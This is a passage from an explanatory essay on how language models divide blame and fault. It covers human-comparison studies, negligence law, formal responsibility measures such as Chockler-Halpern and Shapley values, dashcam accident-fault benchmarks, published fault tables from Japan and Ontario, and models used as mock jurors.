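These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer with a number immediately. Current models often reason at length first, which might let them work out whether Ben could have lifted the box. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) used a similar method for judgments about causes, fitting small networks of causes and effects to the answers of people and newer models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought the models that had agreed least with people closer to them, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85. But those questions were about probabilities, and a model might calculate probabilities correctly without using them to assign blame.

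Reasoning seems to affect responsibility ratings, but not in every model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that ratings of patients' responsibility rose in five of seven model families when extended reasoning was switched on. On average, ratings rose by more than 0.7 scale points for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash, but stayed about the same or fell slightly for Claude Opus. Each rating was of a single patient, so these results can't show whether reasoning also changes how a model compares two people.

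In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Okada, Garg and colleagues had models divide responsibility for outcomes they had helped cause. Two agents foraged for food along a line of nine locations. Locations further along offered more food but a higher risk of capture by a predator. Each agent chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the result. Each then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. All 800 agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, one of the ten models in the box-lifting follow-up. Their instructions made them cautious, neutral or bold. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people.

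People and agents both took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner. For people, this effect was stronger after a capture than after a successful harvest (0.066 against 0.042), so the bolder partner accepted more of the blame. For the agents, it was weaker after a capture (0.036 against 0.049). Both also claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the gap was smaller for the agents. The model again came closer to people on successes than on failures, this time when judging its own conduct. The asymmetry therefore seems less likely to be specific to the box game, although one model from 2024 is weak evidence about current ones.

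### Matched cases in a test of fault

If every lift had involved two equally strong contestants, GPT-4 and people would have blamed the same person each time, but for different reasons. A test of fault can hide the same kind of difference. In most accidents, the person who took less care also did more to cause the harm, so a model that considers only one of these factors will usually agree with a judge who considers both, no matter how many ordinary accidents the test includes.

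Checking the percentages may not reveal it either. A tolerance of 15 points either way, which suits human judgments of two-party cases, would accept the force formula's answers in the first two rows of the table of lifts, where they differ from the ensemble's by 8 and 6 points. The force formula would fail only in the last row, where the difference is 30 points. A test therefore needs cases where the competing reasons lead to answers further apart than its tolerance. A small change to a case can be enough. If the box in the middle row weighed 5 instead of 8, the ensemble formula would put about two thirds of the blame on Ben, who could now have saved the lift alone, while the force formula would still put 56 percent on Ann.

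The same method works for traffic. Suppose two drivers each brake one second too late and together injure a cyclist. One is a learner who is concentrating hard, and the other is an experienced driver reading a message. A model that divides the fault equally is probably counting only the late braking. A researcher could check this by writing a second version in which both drivers are reading messages and nothing else changes. If the model gives the same shares again, the difference in care did not affect its answer. Matching the two versions also avoids a doubt about the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, which uses different stories for people who could foresee the harm and people who could not.

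Such a pair can show that a model ignores effort, but not why. Xiang and colleagues consider whether models reason badly about what could have happened, fail to treat it as relevant, or have learned from internet text that emphasises results. A researcher could ask the model separately whether Ben would have lifted the box with half his strength. If it answers correctly and still blames Ann equally, it can work out what would have happened but gives it no weight. Xiang and colleagues also suggest telling the model that the contestants will work together again, which would make their willingness to try more obviously relevant.

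### Effort or reasonable care

Scoring models against the human ratings assumes that people are right to count effort. They surely are in the last row of the table, if the question is about moral blame. Ann used three quarters of her strength and could not have saved the lift, while Ben made little effort, so blaming them equally would be hard to justify. People also consider ability in other tasks. In Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado's *Blame the Skilled*, participants judging teams in a darts game considered the players' skill as well as how well they threw.

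Negligence law starts from a different standard, reasonable care. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal applied it to a learner driver in *Nettleship v Weston*. Mrs Weston was having a driving lesson when she hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. Lord Justice Salmon held that a learner must drive with "the same degree of skill and care" as a competent and experienced driver, according to PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*. She was liable no matter how hard she had tried. *Imbree v. McNeilly* (2009) recounts that Chief Justice Gleeson of Australia later took the same view, that the standard should be impersonal and not vary with the driver's attributes.

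A rough equivalent for the box game would be to expect each contestant to lift half the weight and divide the blame in proportion to how far each fell short. In the study's lift, Ann falls 1.5 short of her 2.5 and Ben does his part, so she gets all the blame. In the lift with equal effort, Ann falls 3 short and Ben 1, so they split the blame 75 to 25, even though Ann could not have lifted her half at full strength. In the lift with equal force, they share the blame equally. This standard ranks the contestants as the force formula does in all three lifts. A model that ignores personal effort might therefore sometimes be closer than people are to the right answer on a test of legal fault.

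The resemblance is limited because force measures what someone contributed, while negligence concerns how they behaved. A careful driver may hit someone without being negligent. Personal facts also become relevant again when courts divide the fault. American juries may consider whether someone was aware of the risk, and the Scottish judges reduced the girl's share partly because of her age. In the late-braking case, a court would find both the learner and the driver reading the message negligent, but could give the latter the larger share.

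Mrs Weston's instructor was partly at fault too, so the court halved the damages she had to pay him. *Hinkson v Holder*, a later case in which both sides relied on the decision, confirms this. A model that gave her much less than 50 percent of the blame because she was a beginner doing her best would be wrong about the law, but many people would find its answer morally reasonable. A test that includes her case has to specify whether the model should give the legal or the moral answer.

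## Whether shares of blame must add up to 100 percent

The court could halve what Mrs Weston owed because there was one sum of money to divide. Blame may not come in a fixed amount. If shares must add up to 100 percent, the first person's share has to fall when a second person turns out to have been at fault, even though the first person may be just as blameworthy as before.

Suppose a town's eleven-member water committee votes to stop testing a reservoir, and contaminated water then makes dozens of people ill. In one version the vote is 6 to 5, and in the other it is 11 to 0. Everyone who votes yes has the same information and motives. The puzzle is how much responsibility each of them bears, and whether the vote count should affect it.

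### How many votes would have to change

By a simple test of causation, a person's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. All six yes-voters in the 6–5 vote meet this test, since any one of them could have defeated the motion. In the 11–0 vote, the motion would have passed without any single member's vote, so by this test nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees call this kind of gap a responsibility void.

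In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) close the gap by letting other votes change first. They define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice decides the outcome. In the 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 for each yes-voter, so each scores 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other members must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each scores 1/6. Anyone who voted no scores 0. The scores total 6 in the close vote and 11/6, about 1.83, in the unanimous one.

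The score falls fast at first as the margin grows. If the motion passes 7–4, with one vote to spare, each yes-voter's responsibility is already down to 1/2. The score doesn't depend on the size of the group. The only voter in a 1–0 decision scores 1, and so does each member of the majority in a 100–99 decision, although Chockler and Halpern concede that a voter in the larger group may feel the responsibility is more diffuse.

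They also concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their definition leaves out people's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgment. It is closer to a measure of causal contribution than to what most people mean by responsibility.

### What a member believed

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was.

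Suppose a member is sure that ending the tests will make people ill. She thinks that if she votes yes, the result is equally likely to be 6–5 or 11–0. Her degree of blame is the average of 1 and 1/6, which is 7/12, or about 0.58, whatever the actual count is. If she thought there was only a 60 percent chance of illness, her degree of blame would be 0.6 × 7/12, or 0.35. If she saw no risk, it would be 0.

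Degrees of responsibility and blame can differ widely. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has live ammunition, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live ammunition has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A person may form beliefs carelessly. Halpern (2015), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects, and suggests that what the doctor should have known may matter more in a legal argument than what the doctor did know. The same formula can handle such cases by using the beliefs the person should have had. If the committee member saw no risk because she had not read a report that estimated it at 60 percent, her blame is 0 based on her own beliefs and 0.35 based on the beliefs she should have had.

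Degrees of blame have no fixed total either. Six members with a score of 0.35 total 2.1, and eleven total 3.85.

### Dividing a single unit of blame

Under the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss, shares of blame add up to a fixed total. In the committee's case, the calculation has the yes-voters switch their votes to "no" one at a time, in random order. The member whose switch defeats the motion takes all the blame for that ordering, and each member's Shapley value is their average share of the blame over every possible ordering.

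In the 6–5 vote, the first yes-voter to switch defeats the motion. Each of the six is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/6 of the blame. In the 11–0 vote, the sixth to switch defeats the motion, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be sixth, so each gets 1/11. The shares add up to 100 percent in both votes.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with other measures of blame for teams of AI agents that perform worse than they could have. Three of the other measures also apply to the committee. A member's "marginal contribution" is the improvement they could have made alone. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's switch would be decisive if every other yes-voter tossed a coin to decide whether to switch. "Average participation", their own proposal, takes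 the improvement each possible group of members could have made, divides it equally among those in the group who could ever make a difference, and averages the results across groups.

| Measure | Each yes-voter, 6–5 | Total, 6–5 | Each yes-voter, 11–0 | Total, 11–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.17 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
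| Banzhaf index | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 2.71 |
| Average participation | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The measures also differ on which vote makes each member more responsible, since the Banzhaf index is eight times higher in the unanimous vote. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with four agents. When any one agent could have fixed the problem alone, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the loss. When fixing it took two agents, marginal contribution assigned no blame and the Banzhaf index assigned more than the loss. The Shapley value always assigned a total exactly equal to the loss.

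### Properties that conflict

The Shapley value looks like the obvious choice for anyone who wants shares of blame to add up to 100 percent. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate a known theorem that it is the only measure that distributes the whole loss, gives equal blame for equal contributions, and never gives someone less blame when their contribution to the loss goes up.

But it can penalise someone for making the better choice. Suppose a surveyor works with a careless colleague on a project worth up to 10 points. She can work quickly or spend time checking his figures.

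| | Colleague is careless | Colleague is careful |
|---|---|---|
| She works quickly | 0 | 10 |
| She checks his figures | 2 | 5 |

With two people, her Shapley value is the average of how much she could improve the result with her colleague as he is and how much she could improve it if he were doing his best. If she works quickly, those improvements are 2 and 0 points, so her blame is 1 point out of a loss of 10. If she checks, they are 0 and 5 points, so her blame is 2.5 points out of a loss of 8. Checking is the better choice given how her colleague behaves, but it raises her share of the blame from 10 percent to 31 percent.

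Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no measure can distribute the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to people who could never have helped, and also avoid penalising better choices. Average participation drops the requirement to distribute the whole loss, but still offers only a weaker guarantee against penalising better choices, which the Shapley value doesn't offer at all.

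Uncertainty is another reason to leave some blame unassigned. They propose that nobody should receive more blame merely because the record of what people did is incomplete. If the 6–5 vote was a secret ballot, any given member may have voted no, so the only way to be certain of not over-blaming anyone is to assign zero blame to all eleven. If the shares had to total 100 percent, an equal division would put about 9 percent on each member, including the five who opposed the motion.

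### The bucket and the pie

Someone could also reject the fixed total on moral grounds, without relying on these results about formulas. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) answered the argument that a person who talks someone else into a crime can't be punished for it because the one who commits it uses up all the responsibility. He replied that if two people commit a murder together, each may get the full sentence a lone murderer would get. He wrote that responsibility is not "a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". On this view, all six yes-voters could be fully responsible, for a total of 600 percent, and so could all eleven, for a total of 1,100 percent.

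The philosopher Michael Zimmerman made a similar objection in 1985, using the image of a pie instead of a bucket. He denied that a person is ever less responsible simply because other people are responsible too.

If a person's blame shrank as others joined in, wrongdoers could reduce their blame by finding accomplices. *Who Is Responsible* gives the example of someone who wants to kill a rival trapped in a pit and recruits a million people to drop in a grain of sand each. If they divide the blame, nobody bears a significant amount. Similarly, suppose the committee's chair already has six votes, including his own, and persuades the five opponents to join him. Counting only the votes, his degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/6 and his Shapley value from 1/6 to 1/11. (If the model of the case also includes his lobbying, as a single change that would restore the 6–5 vote, his degree of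 responsibility falls only to 1/2.) Yet the decision is just as harmful, and he has drawn five more people into it.

This seems a strong objection to treating any of these numbers as measures of moral blame. It is a weaker objection to treating them as measures of causal contribution, because his vote did matter less once he had five votes to spare.

However, even causal contribution is disputed. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* describes two assassins, unaware of each other, who shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet would have killed him. In the other, he is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him. If contributing means producing the death, each assassin contributed more in the first version, because his bullet alone was enough to kill. If it means making a difference, each contributed more in the second, because he could have saved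 the victim by not firing. Chockler and Halpern's formula fits the second view, giving each assassin a score of 1/2 in the first version and 1 in the second.

Bernstein finds it plausible that responsibility is proportional to causal contribution, but thinks both readings are legitimate and that no leading theory of causation gives the right proportions. The principle also makes responsibility depend partly on luck. The assassins do and intend the same thing in both versions, and neither knows how hardy the victim is. Similarly, a committee member's responsibility would depend on how ten other people voted.

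In *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs defend the proportionality principle. They argue for measuring how close an act came to being sufficient for the outcome, rather than necessary for it, which favours the first reading. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* argues instead that an act either contributed or it didn't, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a large but unnecessary contribution counts for more than a small but necessary one.

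One can also reject the fixed total and still hold that a joint cause bears less responsibility than a sole cause. An assassin whose bullet needed a second bullet to kill the victim did only part of the killing. That would be equally true if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident, in which case nobody would bear the rest of the responsibility. Similarly, in the committee, where a motion needs six votes, each yes-voter might bear one sixth of the responsibility whether the vote was close or unanimous, since each supplied a sixth of the votes needed. The total would then be 1 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one.

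### Why courts can still use percentages

A lawyer could accept most of this and still use percentages, because the court is dividing a loss. Suppose the illnesses cost $660,000, and the yes-voters are personally liable and equally at fault. The victims can recover that sum only once, however many people are fully to blame. Equal shares would be $110,000 each after the 6–5 vote and $60,000 each after the 11–0 vote. Prison sentences can multiply as Nozick describes, but if every wrongdoer paid full compensation, the victims would receive several times what they had lost.

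Joint and several liability makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, so the victims could collect all $660,000 from the chair. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their fractions fit this rule poorly. In their example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but if Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. If it had taken both rocks to break the bottle, each would have had a degree of 1, and the owner would still be owed $100, not $200.

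Several liability, under which each party pays only its own share, fits the bucket argument less well. The chair cuts his bill from $110,000 to $60,000 by persuading the five opponents, unless the jury gives him a larger share for recruiting them. Under joint and several liability, the victims can still claim the full sum from him, and recruiting the others only gives him more people to ask for contributions.

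### What a model's numbers can mean

A test that requires shares of blame to total 100 percent measures relative fault. Suppose two drivers, each slightly over the speed limit, collide and injure a passenger. In another case, two drunk drivers race each other through a town and injure a passenger in the same way. An even split is reasonable in both cases, so 50/50 answers don't show whether a model distinguishes a small lapse from extreme recklessness. Separate ratings, such as those in SAB-Bench, can show the difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model might give the first two drivers 15 each and the second two 95 each.

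The committee example shows how much else can be hidden by requiring shares of blame to add up to 100 percent. It expresses three views of the case as separate ratings out of 100, then converts those ratings into shares.

| View | Each yes-voter's rating, 6–5 | Each yes-voter's rating, 11–0 | Shares, 6–5 and 11–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who votes yes is fully responsible | 100 | 100 | 17 and 9 percent |
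| Degree of responsibility | 100 | 17 | 17 and 9 percent |
| Each supplies a sixth of a majority | 17 | 17 | 17 and 9 percent |

The shares are identical because the yes-voters are interchangeable. They don't show whether a model excuses people for being part of a crowd. A researcher could find that out by asking the model to rate each voter's blame separately, for both numbers of yes-voters.

The psychologists Teigen and Brun reported in 2011 that when people rate each contributor's responsibility separately, their ratings can total more than 100 percent. This is an arithmetic mistake if the question asked for shares of one whole. But the ratings may be coherent if it asked how responsible each person was, and forcing them to total 100 would then discard part of the judgment. Researchers should treat a model's answers the same way.

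The wording therefore has to make clear whether the researcher wants a share of the total blame or a separate rating for each person. "What percentage of the total blame belongs to the chair?" asks for a share, but if the question is "How much blame does the chair deserve, from 0 to 100?", a model can answer 90 for the chair and 80 for another member without contradicting itself. The same distinction matters when the two sides of a quarrel each ask a model about their own fault. If the model answers 30 to both, some fault is missing only if it meant 30 percent of the total. On a scale of blameworthiness, two answers of 30 may just mean that both sides behaved fairly well.

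Separate ratings can also be converted to shares by dividing each rating by their sum, though the ratings can't be recovered from the shares. But the conversion assumes that a rating of 80 means twice as much blame as a rating of 40, and people and models may not use the scale that way. As with Ann and Ben in the box game, two raters can put the same gap between two people and still imply different splits if one rater scores both people lower. If a test will compare shares with a court's, it is safer to ask for the shares directly and collect ratings in a separate question.

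## Percentages from dashcam videos: tests of fault in traffic accidents

In *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tamura and Shin (2026) gave models frames from dashcam videos of accidents and asked them to divide 100 points of responsibility for each accident between the recording driver and the other party. A model might, for example, assign 60 to a pedestrian and 40 to the driver. It also had to name the party mainly responsible and briefly explain its answer.

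Dashcam footage suits this question because it shows roughly what the driver could see before the crash, and so whether there was time to react. It doesn't measure speed or braking. Tamura and Shin also mostly limited the task to two parties, so the accident with the double-parked van, which involved three, would not fit.

The videos came from MM-AU, a public collection of dashcam accident footage with written notes on the scene, the cause of the accident and ways to prevent it. MM-AU contains no fault percentages, so Tamura and Shin used a language model to generate the answer key. They gave the model eight frames and all the notes for each video, and it returned whole-number percentages with a reason. It rated the recording driver mainly responsible in 52 percent of the videos.

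They then tested GPT-5, which had no training on the task, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that had first been fine-tuned (trained further) on answers from the same labelling model. In the main test, both models received ten frames and all the notes. In another test, they received only the description of the scene.

| Model and input | Exact match | Within 10 points | Within 20 points | Mean absolute error | Main party correct |
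|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, frames and all notes | 38.5% | 79.1% | 86.8% | 12.1 points | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, frames and all notes | 79.1% | 90.1% | 95.6% | 4.9 points | 96.7% |
| GPT-5, scene description only | 23.1% | 45.1% | 57.1% | 24.9 points | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, scene description only | 24.2% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 35.1 points | 59.3% |

Tamura and Shin don't state how many videos they tested on, but every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 91. If that was the total, Qwen's lead over GPT-5 in naming the main party is seven videos.

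### Near misses and reversals

GPT-5's mean absolute error was 12.1 points, but it was mostly closer than that and occasionally very far off. Out of 91 videos, it matched the key exactly in 35, missed by up to 10 points in 37 and missed by 11 to 20 points in 7. Even if all those misses were as large as possible, the error on the remaining 12 videos would have to average about 49 points to produce a mean of 12.1.

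An error of that size usually reverses the judgment, such as from 75–25 to 26–74. GPT-5 assigned the most blame to the wrong party in 10 videos, so most of its serious errors were probably disagreements about who was chiefly to blame. In one of Tamura and Shin's examples, the recording driver follows a motorcycle too closely and the motorcycle slows abruptly. In the answer key, the driver is mainly responsible. GPT-5 blamed the motorcyclist more, and its share for the driver was 30 points below the key's figure.

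Fine-tuning raised the rate of exact matches by 41 percentage points, but the rate of answers within 10 points by only 11. Qwen's gain over GPT-5 therefore came mostly from matching the labelling model's numbers more precisely. The invented answers below show why that precision may matter little, and what kinds of answers a 10-point band accepts.

| Key, driver–other party | Model's answer | Exact match | Within 10 points | Main party correct |
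|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 75–25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 55–45 | 45–55 | No | Yes | No |
| 90–10 | 100–0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60–40 | 95–5 | No | No | Yes |

The first answer fails under exact match, although hardly anyone could justify choosing 80 over 75. The second and third answers fall within the 10-point band, but the second changes who was more at fault and the third clears the other party completely. The last answer would pass a test that checks only which party was mainly at fault, even though it nearly eliminates a 40 percent share.

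### An answer key written by a model

Qwen's exact matches are hard to interpret because the same labelling model produced both its training and test answers. Suppose the labelling model gave a split of 80–20 or 20–80 for four fifths of the videos. A model that had learned only to identify the party mostly at fault and assign it 80% would match the test answers exactly in nearly four fifths of cases, without assessing how careless anyone had been. Tamura and Shin acknowledge that fine-tuning anchors the model to the specific percentages in its training data.

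The test also counts the labelling model's mistakes as correct answers. If that model tends to assign too little blame to drivers who hit motorcyclists, a model fine-tuned on its labels will learn to do the same, and its score will rise. Tamura and Shin set the labelling model to give its most probable answer every time, which makes the labels more consistent but doesn't correct a bias. They don't say which model they used. If it was GPT-5 or a closely related model, then GPT-5's score of 79.1 percent partly measures how well it agrees with its own labels or those of a similar model.

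They acknowledge most of this. They warn that the labels are neither expert judgments nor legal findings, and that because the labels aren't based on any particular country's law, they may confuse causal contribution with legal responsibility. They recommend checking the labels with human experts. This would take little work for such a small test set, and having several people judge each video would be enough to show whether the labels are within the range of human opinion.

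When the models were tested without video frames, they also lacked the written notes on the cause of the accident. Tamura and Shin conclude from the resulting drop in scores that the video contains information about responsibility that text cannot supply, but the missing notes could also have contributed to the drop. A note that the driver was following too closely, for example, nearly states who was at fault. To isolate the video's contribution, the researchers would have to keep all the notes and remove only the frames.

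Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, came closer to that comparison. They selected about 1,000 MM-AU videos that made sense under Chinese traffic law and had models choose among six types of responsibility, each tied to particular statutes. With the human-written accident text alone, their system was right 81.4 percent of the time. Adding a description generated from the video raised this to 82.3 percent. Looking up laws and having several copies of a model review the case brought it to 86.4 percent. The text evidently contained most of the information needed, and the system followed the text when the two descriptions conflicted.

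A language model drafted the labels for this test too, but people with driving experience and basic legal knowledge checked and revised them. This is an improvement, although reviewers may accept a plausible draft label that they wouldn't have written themselves.

### Main, equal or none

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *AITP*, relied on human judgments for the responsibility labels in their benchmark, DecaTARA. It contains 67,941 traffic videos for ten tasks, and 6,254 of them have these labels. Three trained annotators judged each of the labeled videos independently and settled disagreements in discussion with certified traffic safety specialists. The possible labels are main responsibility for a named party, equal responsibility for two parties, and no accident.

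The annotators used percentages of fault to choose these labels. A party with more than 70 percent of the fault has main responsibility, while parties with "roughly 50–60% fault each" share it equally. Two parties can't both have 60 percent, so the second rule presumably refers to the larger share. Shares above 60 percent and up to 70 percent therefore have no clear category. The 67 percent that a Miami jury assigned to the driver in the Tesla case falls in this gap, as does the 70 percent that the Scottish appeal court assigned to the girl who ran into the road.

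DecaTARA's labels also treat 75–25 and 100–0 as the same answer, so a model could entirely overlook the mistake of a driver who was 25% at fault and still be marked correct.

Zhou and Zhang also gave the name AITP to the model they trained for the task. It gave the right label for 72.2 percent of accident videos, while four general-purpose models scored between 6 and 34 percent. The gap is weak evidence of how well the general-purpose models judge fault, because they mostly answered that there had been no accident. They correctly labeled 97 to 99 percent of the videos without an accident, compared with 81 percent for AITP, which sometimes mistook a near miss for a crash.

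Most of AITP's improvement came from learning to understand accident footage. Its base model, Qwen3-VL, scored 19 percent on accident videos. Accuracy rose to 36 percent after training on ordinary driving, 52 percent after training to detect accidents, and 72 percent after training to describe and explain them. Giving it the relevant traffic laws added only half a percentage point. To measure how well a model divides fault, a researcher would have to score it only on crashes it had recognised, or describe the crashes to it in words.

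An earlier dataset, *CADD* (Shen and Wu, 2025), has even coarser labels, which mark the recording driver as either fully at fault or not at fault. It contains 792 dashcam videos from Chinese websites, each linked to one of six traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance or giving way when turning. Traffic police decided any label on which the three annotators disagreed. Shen and Wu left out accidents in which responsibility was unclear.

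They report no scores for any model. They report that the recording driver was not at fault in 73.6 percent of the videos, and argue that this balance keeps a model from learning that the recording driver is always innocent. Yet a model that always gave that answer would be right 73.6 percent of the time. Drivers may be more willing to post footage of other people's mistakes than of their own, which would skew any such collection toward videos in which the recording driver is not at fault.

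The links to statutes are still useful because they can expose faulty reasoning behind a correct verdict, as when a model blames the right driver but cites the rule on reversing for a collision between two cars moving forward. They can't show how much each violation should count when both drivers committed one.

### Percentages learned from earlier cases

*Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,584 accident videos, each with a liability report that cites the applicable law and divides the responsibility. The paper's system, TrafficRAG, first describes the video in words. It then searches 265 traffic provisions and 671 other cases for relevant material and has a language model, Qwen3-Max, write a report based on what it finds.

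TrafficRAG's shares of blame had a mean absolute error of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The fine-tuned Qwen's error of 4.9 points isn't directly comparable, because it comes from different videos and a different answer key.

| What the system could consult | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Neither laws nor earlier cases | 31.8 points |
| Laws only | 23.6 points |
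| Earlier cases only | 15.7 points |
| Both | 10.4 points |
| Both, with a check that they support each other | 5.5 points |

Earlier cases reduced the error about twice as much as the laws did. This makes sense because a law can prohibit opening a car door into a cyclist's path, but it usually doesn't specify whether doing so deserves 70 or 90 percent of the fault. That number comes from officials' past decisions. A legal assistant ought to follow those decisions, but copying them well doesn't show that a system can weigh carelessness in a new kind of case.

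The origin of the percentages in the answer key is also somewhat unclear. Li and colleagues describe the liability reports as official but also say that annotators completed the reference reports. Like Shen and Wu, Li and colleagues revised or excluded ambiguous cases, so the results mainly concern accidents where the annotators could settle on an answer.

### Fixed tables in Japan and Ontario

Some legal systems have published their usual fault shares, which researchers could use instead of creating their own answer key. In Japan, people settling traffic disputes widely use a set of standard ratios. Okamoto, Kanda and Ishida (2006) recount the history of these ratios in *交通事故事例に関する過失割合の認定基準と大学生の責任判断との相違*. Judges who specialised in traffic cases led the work, with advice from lawyers and insurers, and completed the first version in 1975. They considered who had priority under traffic law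 in each type of accident, then compared figures based on their own experience and intuition. They wanted similar accidents to produce similar results whichever judge heard the case.

The fault ratios change as judges reconsider them. When two cars enter a junction on a yellow light and one turns across the other's path, the table used to assign 60 percent of the fault to the turning driver. A 2004 revision lowered this to 50 percent, partly because many drivers turn on yellow and both drivers had broken the same rule. A model that gave the old figure would now be 10 percentage points off, even though the drivers' conduct is the same.

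Okamoto and colleagues also asked 112 students to divide 100 percent of the fault in eleven accidents from the table. Where the priorities were clear, the students' averages were close to the table's figures. For example, when a driver turned on a red light and hit a pedestrian who was also crossing on red, the driver's share was 80 percent in the table and 77 percent in the students' average. But their averages differed from the 2004 table by at least 10 points in six of the eleven cases, including the yellow-light case, where they had been close to the old figure.

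In the other five cases, each party had priority in one respect but not in another. In one, a turning car that had entered on green collided with a car that was going straight through on yellow but had priority over turning traffic. The students also disagreed more with one another in the cases where their average was further from the table, with a correlation of 0.81. The table is therefore a weaker guide to ordinary moral judgment in the mixed cases, where a test of shared fault would be most informative.

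Whether the students had a driving licence also affected their answers somewhat. Those with a licence blamed drivers more when the driver was mainly at fault, and those without one blamed pedestrians more when the pedestrian was mainly at fault. An answer key written only by licensed drivers could therefore differ from one written by people who mostly walk.

Insurers in Ontario have less discretion. The province's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990) require them to match a collision to a described situation and apply the shares of fault listed for it, which are always 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

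| Collision between cars A and B | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| B hits A from behind in the same lane | 0 | 100 |
| B overtakes A as A turns left at an intersection | 25 | 75 |
| B overtakes A as A turns left into a driveway | 50 | 50 |
| Nobody can establish whether either driver ran the traffic light | 50 | 50 |
| All cars are moving, B hits A from behind, and C hits B from behind | 0 | 50 |

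An answer of 50–50 can therefore mean either that both drivers were equally at fault or that nobody knows. A model scored against an answer key based on these rules would have to give the same answer in both situations, although its confidence should be very different.

In the last row, the shares for the collision between A and B add up to only 50 percent. Insurers treat the collision between B and C separately, with all the fault on C. Presumably the missing half reflects C's part in pushing B forward. A test that required shares to total 100 would reject the official answer. Even fixed rules leave room for argument. Lo Cicero's *Chain Reaction Collisions in Loss Transfer May Require a Leapfrog of Logic* discusses a 2017 court case in which two insurers disputed when this rule applies, after a chain collision involving three moving vehicles and a fourth that had stopped.

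### Would a table make a better key?

For legal fault, a published table is a better answer key than unchecked answers from a language model. Anyone can inspect it, people with legal authority approved it, and it has more than two or three levels of fault. It also shows researchers how the official answer should change when they change one fact. In Japan, a driver who enters a junction on red and hits a pedestrian who is also crossing on red bears 80 percent of the fault, but only 70 percent if the driver entered on yellow. A model that gives the same share in both cases has not accounted for the color of the driver's light.

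But applying a table takes much less judgment than writing one. *自動車事故過失相殺割合認定支援エキスパートシステム* (1990), an article in a Hitachi journal, reports that an insurer in Japan had software by 1989 to calculate both drivers' shares in collisions between cars. A language model might also do well only because the table was in its training data. If the researcher includes the table in the question, the test mainly measures careful reading.

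The rules also leave out facts that matter morally. Ontario tells insurers to disregard the weather, visibility and the actions of pedestrians. Suppose one driver crosses the centre line to avoid a child who has run into the road, and another crosses it while reading a message. If each hits an oncoming car, the rules treat each as 100 percent at fault for their own collision.

Ontario's lawmakers evidently saw limits to this approach. Insurers must set the rules aside and apply ordinary law if the police charge one driver with an offence such as drunk driving, or driving at least 16 kilometres per hour over the speed limit, and the rules would put any fault on the other driver. The rules therefore don't apply in some cases where one driver behaved much worse than the other.

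A researcher could still use the two centre-line cases by asking what share of fault the driver bears under Ontario's rules, and then how much blame the driver deserves. The answer to the first question should be 100 percent in both cases, and answers to the second would be scored against people's answers. A model that blames the driver who swerved to avoid the child as much as the one reading a message may still answer the first question correctly, but its second answer doesn't account for why the driver crossed the line.

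## Models as jurors: close to the average, with too little spread

Researchers have used models as mock jurors to test how closely their judgments match people's. The models judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty, how much care was reasonable, or how incriminating a confession was, but none of the studies had them divide fault among several parties. The studies are still useful for designing a test that scores models' views of blame against people's, because they record judgments as numbers, as verdicts and as a spread of answers from many jurors. A model can resemble people in one of these respects and not in another.

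### More likely to be guilty, less likely to be convicted

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, repeated an experiment in which people had read an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged the case 768 times, with no memory of earlier answers. Each time, the model rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict.

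| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of guilt | 58.82 | 63.56 |
| Guilty verdicts | 49 percent | 21 percent |

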